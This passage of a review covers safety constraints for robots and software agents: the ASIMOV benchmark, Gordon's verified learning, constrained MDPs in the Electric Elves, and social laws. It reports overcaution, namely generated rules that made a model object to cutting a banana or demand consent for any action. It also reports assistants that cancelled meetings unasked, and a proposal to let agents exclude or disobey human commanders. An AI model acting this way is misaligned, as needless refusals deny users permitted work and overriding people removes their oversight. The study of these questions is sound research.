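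In a harder test, with knives, people and lifelike toy animals in view, the rules clearly helped. Without them, 9 of 50 proposed tasks were acceptable. Giving the rules to the model that proposed tasks raised that to 35 of 50. Adding them to the filter as well left 30 tasks, of which 25 were acceptable, so the filter removed ten acceptable tasks along with ten unacceptable ones.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

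A year later, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, set out to generate such rules from data and measure how well they worked (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model suggested adding a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot, and another edited the picture to include it. The first model then wrote harmless and harmful instructions for the scene, along with rules that would prevent the harmful ones. The resulting test, the ASIMOV benchmark, also contains questions based on hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas. Its evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, and people supplied 1,140 labels.

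A model receives a scene, an instruction and a set of rules, and must decide whether the instruction violates the rules. Its score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable. In a second version, the prompt tells the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still follow the rules strictly. This shows how much its answers depend on the rules rather than on its own judgement.

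Sermanet and colleagues tried 339 constitutions with the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are four of the results:

| Rules | Normal prompt | Reversed values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, with the inaction clause | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

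Under normal conditions, Asimov's laws improved the score by only 1.5 points. Even that comparison is rough, because the model without rules had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. The best constitution did much better with reversed values, but it was almost 300,000 characters long, about 800 times the length of the Three Laws. A document that long would be hard to check, and a robot would need extra time to process it.

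The amendments were meant to fix rules that were too strict in some cases. For example, a robot that may never injure a human being might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. A language model invents such a case, writes an exception and repeats the process. For the First Law, it added the idea of minimising harm. This allows surgery but leaves more to the model's judgement, which may be why the amended laws did worse when the prompt reversed that judgement. Amendment did help many of the longer, generated constitutions.

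The inaction clause matters for some of the benchmark's questions. One instruction tells a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. A model with a long generated constitution classified this as a violation because the rules required dealing with fire hazards. It is unclear whether AutoRT's shorter First Law forbids this, since a robot that walks away from a stove does not itself injure anyone.

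Several generated rules replace Asimov's broad duty with narrower ones, such as reporting hazards, calling for help in an emergency and dealing with problems related to the robot's own task. A robot can often fulfil these by telling a person, who is more likely than the robot to know what everyone is trying to do. This partly answers Weld and Etzioni's objection about other people's goals.

Other rules were so cautious that they discouraged ordinary actions. In a live demonstration, a model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. One generated rule forbade touching door handles without adult supervision, and another required consent before "any actions". Sermanet and colleagues wanted people to edit such rules for each workplace, and noted that the door-handle rule might suit some healthcare settings. Their overall score doesn't show how common needless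 objections are, because it counts them the same as missed dangers.

### A language model that keeps the clause

*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) kept the inaction clause in its rules for a question-answering language model. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, in this case hacking code, can make it behave badly elsewhere. To prevent this, Kolář had the model check its answers against the Three Laws during training, write replacements for those that failed, and learn to prefer the replacements. The prompt for a replacement required an answer that "is not a refusal", so the model could not satisfy the laws just by declining to help.

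Models trained this way scored 91 out of 100 for alignment, compared with 85 for models without the training. A larger language model assigned the scores, and it sometimes gave 85 or 90 to answers that Kolář considered harmless, so the difference is hard to interpret. Kolář also tried a "Four Laws" version, which put a duty to humanity first and extended the inaction clause to it, and two sets of instructions based on the teachings of Jesus and on the legal idea of a reasonable person. The choice of instructions made little difference. The last two contain no inaction clause, so the experiment provides no evidence that the clause had an effect. A model that answers one question at a time also has few opportunities to allow harm through inaction.

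### Measuring when to step in

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice danger in time for a robot to prevent an injury. It uses 287 short artificial videos made for ASIMOV-2.0, a new version of the benchmark. Five people watched each video and marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury, and the models had to find the same moment. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, which is a long time if someone is falling, and came within half a second in 56 per cent of the videos.

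Choosing a useful response was also harder than recognising a risk. In written scenarios, three leading models of 2025 identified the likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average, but the best score for judging how a proposed action would affect the danger was 74 per cent. The video test leaves out much of the difficulty that worried Weld and Etzioni. The models received a short clip and a question about it, while a working robot has to decide where to look, and for how long, before it continues its work.

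Newer models still make many mistakes on a different test. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argued in *EmbodiSafety* that yes-or-no questions and tests of rule-following do not adequately show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model they tested, got the complete decision right in 56.1 per cent of short tasks and 61.5 per cent of longer ones.

According to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind has also begun to test whether a robot's reasoning model can refuse unsafe actions and whether it asks a person when it is uncertain, using a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. The model can also stop the robot when people come near. That may be sensible in a factory, but a hospital robot that froze near people would be of little use. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, objects that ASIMOV-Agentic tests the model without settling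 what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

High refusal scores should be interpreted with similar care. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports Google's own figure of 99.5 per cent for resisting disguised unsafe orders, but a robot that refused every order would presumably score 100. Google also measured how often robots completed tasks safely, and reported a 43 per cent improvement when people were nearby. This is a better test of whether caution stops a robot acting, because a robot that does nothing completes no tasks.

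## Can an agent that learns still keep its constraints?

An agent that changes its own plan can keep its constraints if it rechecks the plan after every change, and some kinds of change need no recheck. Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory showed this for one type of plan in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), a response to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. Her examples include planetary rovers that have to adapt to unforeseen conditions.

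The 1994 planner tests actions while it builds a plan, so its guarantee covers only that plan. A learning agent later changes the plan. Suppose an engineer has checked that a softbot never deletes a user's file, and the softbot later learns to run a clean-up command whenever the disk fills. The engineer's check didn't cover that command. The softbot could recheck the whole plan, but that may take too long. Gordon therefore wanted agents to be adaptive, predictable and timely. She called an agent "Asimovian" if it could verify, reasonably efficiently, that its learning had preserved the properties its user had specified.

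### Plans as automata

Gordon considered the First Law too general to implement directly. Somebody first has to turn it into properties that a program can test, such as "Never delete a user's file."

Her agents' plans are finite-state automata. Each state stands for a subtask and has its own list of allowed actions. Each transition between states has a condition specifying which actions, including those of other agents, lead along it. The agent picks an allowed action, observes what the others did, moves to the next state and repeats indefinitely. The automaton doesn't specify which allowed action to pick, so a plan has a property only if every sequence of allowed choices satisfies it.

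The whole procedure has five steps:

1. An engineer writes the plan, or an evolutionary algorithm produces it in simulation by altering candidate plans and keeping the better ones.
2. Before release, a model checker tests the plan against the properties, and someone repairs it if it fails.
3. In the field, the agent alters the plan with a learning operator, for example one that adds or removes a transition.
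4. The agent rechecks the plan, unless a proof shows that this operator is safe.
5. If the recheck fails, the agent tries another operator or repairs the plan.

Most of the paper is about step 4. It assumes that repair is possible but doesn't develop a method for it.

The running example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. Rover F collects samples far away and delivers them to rover I, which carries them to lander L. Each rover has two states and two actions, while the lander has three of each, for transmitting to Earth, pausing and receiving. Rover I must never deliver while the lander is transmitting, because the lander would then be taking in new data while sending old data:

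> P1: □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

The symbol □ means "always". P1 is an invariance property, which bans an action or combination of actions at all times. Gordon also studied response properties, written □(p → ◇q), where ◇ means "eventually". Whenever the trigger p occurs, the response q must eventually follow. For example, if F delivers, L must eventually receive. A response property can oblige an agent to act, which a dont-disturb constraint never does. It sets no deadline, so a lander could satisfy it after any finite delay.

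To check P1, the model checker combines the three plans into one with 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. It then searches from every permitted starting state for a point at which rover I can deliver while the lander transmits, and finds none. The lander's own plan allows it to transmit while rover I delivers, so P1 holds only because the lander is never in its transmitting state when rover I is ready to deliver. A designer reading the plans one at a time could easily miss this.

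Checking a response property takes more work. The model checker looks for a reachable loop that the agents could follow forever after a trigger without producing the response. This finds every failure, because an endless run through a plan with finitely many states must repeat some of them.

### Changes that need no recheck

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. Gordon proved that this cannot break any property the plan already had. Let L(S) be the set of all infinite action sequences that plan S allows, and let S′ be the plan after the deletion. Deleting something from a plan can remove sequences but cannot add any, so:

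> L(S′) ⊆ L(S)

Every sequence in L(S) satisfied the property, and every sequence in L(S′) is also in L(S), so the new plan satisfies it too. The proof works for plans of any size. It even covers deleting a transition between a trigger and its response, because every sequence that used that transition is removed as well.

The proof considers only infinite sequences, so an agent stranded after a trigger, with no move left, would not break a response property. Gordon excludes this case by requiring plans to specify a next state whatever happens. Deleting too much can also leave a plan that allows no sequences. Such a plan satisfies every property, much as the empty plan satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so the learner has to check that its plan still allows some action.

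Other operators have weaker guarantees:

| Learning operator | Preserves invariance properties? | Preserves response properties? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, specialise it (let fewer actions use it), or delete an action | Yes | Yes |
| Move an action from one transition to another existing one, or make it lead back to the same state ("stay") | Yes, in a single plan | Not always |
| Add a transition, generalise one (let more actions use it), or add an action | Not always | Not always |
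| Move an action to a new transition that leads to a different state | Not always | Not always |

"Stay" is safe for invariance properties in a single plan because it only makes the agent remain in a state after taking an action it could already take there. If the agent could not reach a forbidden action before, it still can't.

The same operator can break a response property. In one of the paper's counterexamples, action d must eventually follow action a. One could think of a as locking a file and d as unlocking it. Originally, a moves the agent from state 2 to state 3. The operator "stay" changes a so that it leaves the agent in state 2, where the agent can take a again. The plan now allows the sequence b, a, a, a, …, in which the agent locks the file and never unlocks it.

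"Stay" can also break an invariance property when several agents have separate plans. Suppose the lander, L, changes its plan so that, after transmitting while rover I receives, it stays in its transmitting state instead of moving to its receiving state. If F delivers while I receives and L transmits, rover I moves to its delivering state and the lander stays where it is. Gordon uses this case to show that the combined plan can now reach a new joint state. Under her transition rules, rover I can deliver at the next step while L transmits, which breaks P1. The lander gained no new action, but it changed when its actions could coincide with the rover's. Only the deletions and specialisations in the first row of the table remain safe for agents with separate plans.

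### Rechecking only what changed

The agent has to recheck for the remaining operators, but it can skip much of the work. Suppose three agents each have a 45-state plan, and one of them changes where a single action leads from a single state. The combined plan has 45³ = 91,125 states, of which only 45² = 2,025 include the altered state. The incremental algorithm updates only those 2,025 states, and only for the altered action.

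The recheck then starts from whichever of those 2,025 states the earlier search had reached. It follows the altered action for one step and continues as an ordinary search. Everything before the altered action is unchanged since the plan passed, so the algorithm does not need to examine it again. In the worst case, the altered action leads back to almost every state, and the recheck takes as long as a full search.

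If there is only one agent, or the agents share one plan, a much faster check is possible for changes that only generalise an existing transition. For an invariance property, the agent checks whether it can ever reach the state where the transition begins and, if so, whether the property forbids the newly allowed action. This determines exactly whether the change violates the property. Gordon notes that the check is similar to the 1994 planner's own test.

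For a response property, the quick check has two rules:

- The new action must not be a trigger.
- If every action that already used the transition was a response, the new action must be one too, because some earlier trigger may depend on getting its response there.

These rules never accept a change that breaks the property, but they reject some harmless changes, for instance when the response would have come later anyway.

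### The experiments

Gordon timed the algorithms on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. In each run, three agents had randomly generated plans of 25 or 45 states each, with 12 possible joint actions. She used five invariance properties and five response properties, with six runs for each. The baseline was a full model check from scratch, including the time to recombine the plans where necessary. These are the average times for the 45-state plans:

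| Change | Property | Full recheck | Fastest incremental recheck | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one transition, separate plans | Invariance | 0.405 s | 0.0011 s | about 350 times |
| Any one transition, separate plans | Response | 0.771 s | 0.093 s | about 8 times |
| Generalisation, shared plan | Invariance | 0.205 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 times |
| Generalisation, shared plan | Response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | about 480 million times |

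The paper's claim of a half-billion-fold speed-up comes from the last row, which compares the two quick rules with a full search that took 48 minutes on average. The more general incremental algorithm still took 40 minutes on the same task, so nearly all the gain came from replacing the search with rules made for one operator and one type of property.

The baseline makes the gain look larger than it would be for many agents. The full search found every violation, an average of 12,553 per run, and each one required a further search. An agent that only needs to know whether a change is safe could stop at the first. In the second row of the table, where no violations occurred, a full check of a combined plan with the same number of states took less than a second. Even against that check, the quick rules would be roughly 130,000 times faster.

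The quick rules were also often wrong. They rejected 73 per cent of the changes. A third of their predictions for the smaller plans and half for the larger ones were false alarms. Gordon replied that an agent could test a long series of alternative changes in less time than one full search takes. That is a good answer if many different changes would help the agent. If only one would, as may happen when a part breaks, the agent could follow her other suggestion and run a slower check before giving up on that change. This keeps the full time saving whenever the quick rules accept a change.

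The random plans were also an easy starting point, because Gordon removed every trigger from them so that they would satisfy the response properties before learning. The experiments therefore show what happens when learning introduces a trigger, but not whether learning disturbs a plan that already responds to triggers, as the rovers' plans do. Gordon also implemented the rover example with agents that learned in turn, and reported significant speed-ups for it without giving figures.

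### How much of the call to arms this answers

Gordon adds to the 1994 proposal a method that keeps a given constraint in force while the agent learns. The method leaves the definition of harm to the user, and Gordon ended by asking what sorts of properties would best express Asimov's laws.

Her properties also describe harm in terms of actions, while the 1994 dont-disturb constraints describe it in terms of conditions in the world. "Never delete a user's file" forbids deleting a file even when there is a copy on tape. A designer could instead require a backup before every deletion, and a full model check could test that. But this property concerns an event before the deletion, and the incremental algorithms have been proved sound only for properties that concern later events or ignore order. After any change to its plan other than a deletion or specialisation, the agent would have no proven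 shortcut and might have to recheck the whole plan.

The method also requires plans small enough to write out in full. Its table has an entry for every joint state and action, so three 45-state plans need more than a million entries. A fourth agent with a plan of that size would multiply the number of joint states by 45, to about 4.1 million. Other researchers had already used compressed descriptions to check one system with 10¹²⁰ states, but Gordon left extending her algorithms to such descriptions for later. She also assumed that agents make one change at a time, and her automata cannot represent probabilities.

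Many learning agents now use neural networks, which have no such table of states. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) found that tools for checking single decisions are mature, but checks of behaviour over time still scale poorly. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) offers the closest counterpart to Gordon's safe operators. It computes a range of network weights within which an agent provably avoids actions already labelled unsafe on its original task, so updates inside that range need no recheck. The paper shows this only in small grid worlds. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) provides a version of the repair step, with proofs, for simple control tasks such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

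## How were the constraints extended to uncertainty and to teams?

The 1994 constraints assume that an agent can predict exactly what its actions will do. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov’s First Law*, dropped that assumption. Their agents plan with a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a known probability. The agents look for the choices with the highest expected reward. Users can forbid or require particular behaviour, and the planning algorithm never breaks those instructions to gain more reward.

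Pynadath and Tambe criticized research on adjustable autonomy, in which an agent decides when to act itself and when to hand a decision to a person. Most of it dealt with one agent and one person, and its assumptions broke down in teams. People also wanted safety guarantees that the agent's own view of how best to share decisions might not provide. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the algorithm and the assistants that used it at greater length.

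### The Electric Elves

The Electric Elves were software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an assistant called Friday, named after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch, offered its user as a speaker for research talks, and tracked the user's location with a GPS device attached to a handheld computer. When one Friday postponed a meeting, it notified the other Fridays, which notified their users.

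Friday's hardest decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user was usually a better judge of this than Friday, but might not answer promptly when asked. The other attendees waited in the meeting room until Friday or the user decided.

The first version learned from its users' past choices. One decision tree (a learned set of tests that leads to a choice) determined what to do, and a second determined whether to ask the user. If the second tree led to a question, Friday waited for the answer indefinitely, while colleagues wasted their time. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted alone. Performance improved, but Scerri and colleagues report some dramatic failures:

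- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

The agent in the 1994 paper can always stay safe by doing nothing, but Friday could not, because a room full of people was left waiting when it stayed silent.

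### Deciding when to ask

The researchers replaced the decision trees with an MDP that weighs the cost of a bad decision against the cost of a late one. Suppose Friday asks the user, waits until time T, and then decides alone if no answer has come. The expected utility of this strategy is:

> EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_Friday(T) − W(T)] ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

P(t) is the probability density of the user answering at time t. Q is the expected quality of a decision, which depends on who makes it, and W(t) is the loss from keeping the team waiting until t. The first term covers cases where the user answers in time, and the second covers cases where Friday takes the decision back.

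Friday can also buy time by postponing the meeting, which has a cost of its own. Scerri and colleagues calculated these utilities for a small meeting in which the user plays an active part:

| Strategy | User in the office | User away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 | about −60 million |
| Ask, then decide if no answer comes | 41.9 | 31.4 |
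| Ask, postpone, then decide if no answer comes | 42.05 | 28.0 |

Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message at their desks and an hour on a handheld computer. The enormous negative figure reflects an assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so its exact size means little. The ordering is more informative, showing that asking is worthwhile as long as Friday can take back control of the decision, and that postponing helps in one place but not in the other.

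The actual MDP had 2,800 states for each meeting, mostly because it divided time very finely. It avoided the earlier failures by penalizing them. The penalty for a wrong cancellation was large enough that Friday asked before cancelling, and one long postponement carried a smaller penalty than many short ones. The designers effectively banned a fourth postponement by giving it an infinite penalty.

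When the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, the number of states in which Friday would ask its user rose and then fell. At very high penalties, Friday couldn't risk a slow reply, so it decided alone even though its own judgement was poor. A user who wants a say in important decisions therefore can't rely on the reward function to provide one.

### Four types of constraint

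Users know things about themselves that a designer doesn't, such as whether they always answer questions when they are in the office, but few could express this as probabilities and rewards. The researchers therefore built a tool that lets a user describe situations by features, such as the time of the meeting, and state what Friday must or must not do in them.

A solution to an MDP is a policy, which specifies an action for every state. The constraints limit which policies the agent may adopt:

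| Constraint | What the policy must ensure |
|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The probability of ever reaching the state is 0 |
| Forbidden action | The probability of ever reaching a given state and taking the action there is 0 |
| Required state | The probability of eventually reaching the state is 1 |
| Required action | The probability of eventually reaching a given state and taking the action there is 1 |

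Some users stopped Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime by forbidding every state in which the meeting time was 12 pm. Others forbade every action except "ask" in certain states. A user might do this for states in which he is in his office when a meeting begins, because he knows he will always make the decision himself then.

Unlike dont-disturb, these constraints have no reference state, so a forbidden state violates them however it came about. If Friday's user has forbidden noon meetings and a colleague has already scheduled one, the constraint is violated before Friday does anything. The 1994 dont-disturb constraint would have allowed that meeting and only prevented Friday from creating new ones.

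The constraints can also conflict, because Friday cannot fall back on an empty plan. Doing nothing is an action called "wait", and time passes while Friday does it. One user might require a state that another constraint forbids, so the algorithm needs a rule for such conflicts.

### How the algorithm keeps reward out of it

Value iteration, the standard method for solving an MDP, gives each state a number, the expected reward from that point on. It starts with rough guesses and repeatedly improves them by looking one step further ahead. Scerri and colleagues replaced this number with three values, ⟨F, N, U⟩. F is true if the policy has any chance of breaking a ban from that state. N is the set of requirements the policy is certain to meet, and U is the expected reward.

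In each round, the algorithm calculates the three values for every action available in a state:

1. F is true if the user has forbidden the state, or the action in that state, or if F was true for any state to which the action could lead.
2. N contains the requirements that the state or action meets directly, together with those that appeared in N for every possible next state.
3. U is the immediate reward plus the average of U over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

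The algorithm then picks the best action by comparing the values in order. An action with F false ranks above any action with F true. If two actions have the same F, one ranks above the other if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. The algorithm compares rewards only when F and N are the same, so no amount of reward can make up for a broken ban. The ranking is fixed, like the 1994 one, but it applies to what might happen as well as to what certainly will. Bans outrank requirements, which settles conflicts between the two, but a designer can reverse that order.

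### A worked example with three states

The numbers here are invented, but the steps follow the published algorithm. Friday's user hasn't replied, the meeting starts in half an hour, and the user has forbidden Friday to cancel meetings.

| State | Available action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Wait | 10 | 90% Settled, 10% Stuck |
| Early | Postpone to tomorrow | 2 | Always Settled |
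| Stuck (the meeting is due and the user is missing) | Cancel | −5 | Always Settled |
| Settled | None | 0 | The process ends |

Without the ban, waiting is worth 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 9.5 and postponing is worth 2, so Friday waits. With the ban, the algorithm starts with F false and U equal to 0 in all three states. There are no requirements, so N stays empty and only F and U matter:

| Round | Stuck: cancel | Early: wait | Early: postpone | Choice in Early |
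|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true, −5 | false, 10 | false, 2 | Wait |
| 2 | true, −5 | true, 9.5 | false, 2 | Postpone |

In the first round, the algorithm marks Stuck as dangerous because the only action available there is forbidden. In the second, it also marks waiting as dangerous, because waiting might lead to Stuck. Friday therefore postpones, and would do so even if waiting had a value of a million.

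A large penalty is less reliable than a ban. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 1,000 for a cancellation instead of banning it. Waiting is then worth 10 + 0.1 × (−1,005) = −90.5, and Friday postpones as before. But if the reward for waiting were 200 instead of 10, waiting would be worth 99.5 even with the penalty, so Friday would wait and cancel one meeting in ten.

### What the proof guarantees

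Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following the resulting policy has zero probability of breaking a ban if and only if F is false in its starting state. The proof sorts states by the smallest number of steps in which the policy could lead to a violation. F is immediately true for states at distance zero. A state at distance one can lead to one of those, so F is true there too, and the same reasoning applies at each greater distance. F is false in any state from which no violation is possible, because such a state can lead only to others like it.

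By a second theorem, the agent will meet all the requirements if N contains them all. For requirements, the algorithm is stricter than the definition in the table above. Suppose a user requires a state in which he has answered, and each time Friday asks there is a one-in-ten chance of a reply. If Friday keeps asking, the probability of an answer approaches 1, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees it. The researchers chose to count this as a failure.

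Both guarantees depend on the model. If the MDP gives an event zero probability and it happens anyway, the agent may enter a forbidden state. An MDP also assumes that the agent knows its current state, though it may be unsure what comes next. Friday's location data sometimes poorly predicted what its user was about to do.

A limit of zero is also very strict. In the three-state example, suppose one postponement message in 10,000 is lost and leaves Friday in Stuck. Both actions in Early then have some chance of breaking the ban, so F is true for both. The algorithm falls back on reward and chooses to wait, which is a thousand times more likely than postponing to end in a forbidden cancellation. This follows from the published ordering, though its designers don't discuss it. They do note that the agent can use F to detect an unavoidable violation and warn the user.

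Clarke had made a similar objection to the First Law. A designer could repair the algorithm by making it minimise the probability of a violation before considering reward, or by setting an acceptable level of risk instead.

The treatment of requirements has a smaller gap. If one action meets only requirement A and another meets only requirement B, the ordering doesn't rank the two actions, because neither set of met requirements contains the other. A working program needs a further rule, perhaps a ranking by the user.

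### Results from the deployment

About ten people used the Electric Elves heavily from June to December 2000. The agents ran day and night and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without help. The group also chose speakers for seven research talks by auction among the agents. The software picked five of the speakers and a person picked the other two, once because a first-time visitor was to speak.

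Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the earlier disasters after the switch to the MDP, and that most of their remaining mistakes were minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too soon. But users disliked having their location posted on the web, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

Seven months of daily use is far better evidence than the 1994 proposal had. But the people who built the system were among its users, and they didn't test the two versions side by side. The researchers credit the MDP's costs with preventing the old failures, and they don't report how often a user's constraint changed what Friday did. The deployment therefore supports the planning method more than the constraints.

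The researchers separately tested how the constraints affected computation. They pooled all the users' constraints, which gave ten different ones, and added them to the MDP one at a time. Together, the ten removed 1,180 of 2,760 states from consideration and cut the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. Planning took 28 per cent less time, and 53 per cent less in an enlarged version with 4,400 states.

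Weld and Etzioni couldn't predict whether their constraints would speed up planning. An MDP planner already has a complete list of states and actions, so a ban can only shorten the list. But somebody has to supply that list with all its probabilities, which is practical for a meeting but much less practical for a whole file system.

Later researchers kept the idea of letting people overrule an MDP. In *Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising*, an operator can forbid actions in particular situations and label states as desired, undesired or forbidden. The operator gives this advice once and the planner reuses it. The "undesired" label lets the operator express dislike of a state without banning it. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein worked on planners that obey ethical constraints under uncertainty, and added the philosophical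 idea of a moral community.

### When a constraint protects one person at the team's expense

Friday's reward function counted the time of everyone at the meeting, but its constraints came from individual users and took priority over reward. Suppose a user forbids every action except "ask" while he is in his office. If he is on the telephone and ignores the question, Friday may not postpone the meeting or announce that he isn't coming. His colleagues wait, as they did under the first version of the system, and the policy stays the same however much time they lose. A guarantee for one person can therefore burden everyone else, and the algorithm has no constraint that the others could use to object.

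Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2007), in *Asimovian Multiagents*, took up the problem of teams directly. Unexpected failures in mixed teams of people and agents had led them to try to give such teams guarantees based on Asimov's first two laws, the ban on harm and the duty to obey. They identified three difficulties:

- Asimov wrote the laws for one robot dealing with one human being, whereas a deployed system has to work in a team.
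- Words such as "harm" are abstract, and a program needs a concrete meaning for them.
- Neither agents nor people have perfect information, so they must apply the laws while uncertain about the facts.

The third difficulty was their main concern. They argued that an agent must detect when it is uncertain and overcome that uncertainty while still obeying the laws. They worked in two domains and implemented the laws differently in each, which is a sensible response to the second difficulty because harms such as a lost hour and a burnt building have little in common except that someone would want to prevent them.

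### Fire engines and human orders

A disaster-response system built by some of the same researchers shows why the duty to obey is awkward in a team. *The DEFACTO System for Human Omnipresence to Coordinate Agent Teams* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) describes a simulated city where fires spread from building to building. Software agents represented the fire engines, and a person acted as incident commander. The commander could watch the city on a map or move through it in three dimensions, and received a list of tasks that the agents had handed over.

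Three people took part. The researchers compared a fully autonomous team with three arrangements that involved the commander:

- The commander made all the decisions.
- Each agent acted alone and passed on tasks it couldn't perform immediately.
- The agents tried to decide as a team and consulted the commander if they failed.

Each person worked with four, six and ten fire engines, and the score was the number of buildings saved, averaged over three runs.

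Human involvement helped when the team had four engines, but with ten, the autonomous team did better than every other arrangement for two of the three people. The autonomous team kept improving as it gained engines. Under both arrangements that shared decisions between agents and commander, however, results for two of the people got worse when the number of engines rose from four to six. The researchers attributed the decline to human involvement and wanted agents to be able to choose between arrangements and, in extreme circumstances, even exclude people.

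Three people are too few to establish how often a commander does harm, and the experiment didn't test any of Asimov's laws. But it makes a conflict between the first two laws easy to imagine. If obeying the commander will let more buildings burn with people inside, the First Law takes priority over the order. But an agent that refuses needs to know that its forecast is better than the commander's judgement.

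Suppose a commander sends an engine away from a burning warehouse. The agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the order is a mistake and obeying it would lose five buildings, and a 40 per cent chance that the commander has seen something the agent hasn't and obeying would save ten. On average, obeying saves one building (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5), so the agent should obey even though it believes the order is probably wrong. Asking the commander a quick question would be better still if he has time to answer. If he is busy with ten engines, the agent faces the same problem that Friday faced with the meeting.

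### Rules for the whole team

Agents can also harm a team when each follows its own constraints. In the earlier example, `thesis.tex` is on both disk and tape. One softbot deletes the disk copy, which the 1994 tape constraint allows because the tape copy remains. A second softbot, tidying the tapes, erases the tape copy because the file is on disk. Each plan would be safe if the other softbot did nothing, but together they destroy both copies.

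Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed social laws for situations like this. A social law restricts what every agent in a group may do, just as traffic rules restrict every driver. For the softbots, a law could require an agent to reserve a file and then check that another copy exists before removing any copy. The second softbot would have to wait, and would then find only one copy left.

A social law must also leave every agent able to reach its goals. "Nobody may delete anything" would protect the thesis but fail this requirement, because the first softbot could never free disk space. The 1994 constraints have no such requirement, so a consistent set can still stop an agent from doing anything. Social laws therefore address conservative inaction at the design stage, before anybody gives an order the agents have to refuse.

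To apply the test, the designer needs to know what goals the agents will have. This requirement is reasonable for robots that carry parts around a factory. But a softbot that accepts any request from any user has no fixed list of goals, so at best the designer can check the most common ones. A social law also works only if all the agents follow it, since one badly written program could delete the thesis without reserving it.

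### Policies enforced from outside

Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues dealt with that last problem by enforcing policies from outside the agent. A separate part of the system checks what an agent tries to do and can stop it, so enforcement doesn't depend on how well the agent is programmed. This suits teams whose members come from different developers, as well as agents that learn. Gordon's agents had to recheck their plans after most changes, but an outside check applies to each attempted action, whatever plan produced it.

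But a check at the moment of action can come too late. In the three-state example, suppose an outside guard enforces the ban on cancelling, and Friday's planner doesn't take the ban into account. Friday waits, because waiting has the higher expected reward. One time in ten it ends up in Stuck and tries to cancel, and the guard stops it. Friday has kept its user's rule but has no permitted action left, while the other people at the meeting wait for news. Pynadath and Tambe's planner avoids this because it looks ahead and never enters Stuck.

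The two designs work well together. If the planner also receives the policies, it can avoid dead ends, and the guard catches the planner's mistakes. Neither design helps with a badly chosen rule, such as a ban on `rm` that still lets an agent empty a file.

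## Have later definitions of harm solved the problems of 1994?

Later researchers have solved some of these problems, but mostly for small worlds they could model completely. They found better reference states than the 1994 paper's, built planners that avoid harms nobody listed, and defined harm in terms of people's welfare and not just the truth of sentences. These methods need information that Weld and Etzioni tried to do without, such as what other people are about to do or how much worse off a loss leaves someone.

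### Measuring harm when other people act

Dont-disturb measures harm against the state of the world when the order arrives. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compared this baseline, or reference state, with two others. Their agents learned from rewards and lost reward whenever the world departed from the baseline. The paper doesn't cite the 1994 call to arms.

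One of their tests is a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to walk to a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt on the way. A designer could measure side effects against the starting state or against inaction (what would have happened if the agent had done nothing). The table applies both measures to the condition of the dish. Its stopped-belt case is an addition to the published example.

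| Situation | What happens to the dish | Differs from the starting state? | Differs from inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt stopped, agent walks past | It stays uneaten | No | No |
| Belt stopped, agent knocks the dish to the floor | It is ruined | Yes | Yes |
| Belt running, agent walks past | The customer eats it | Yes | No |
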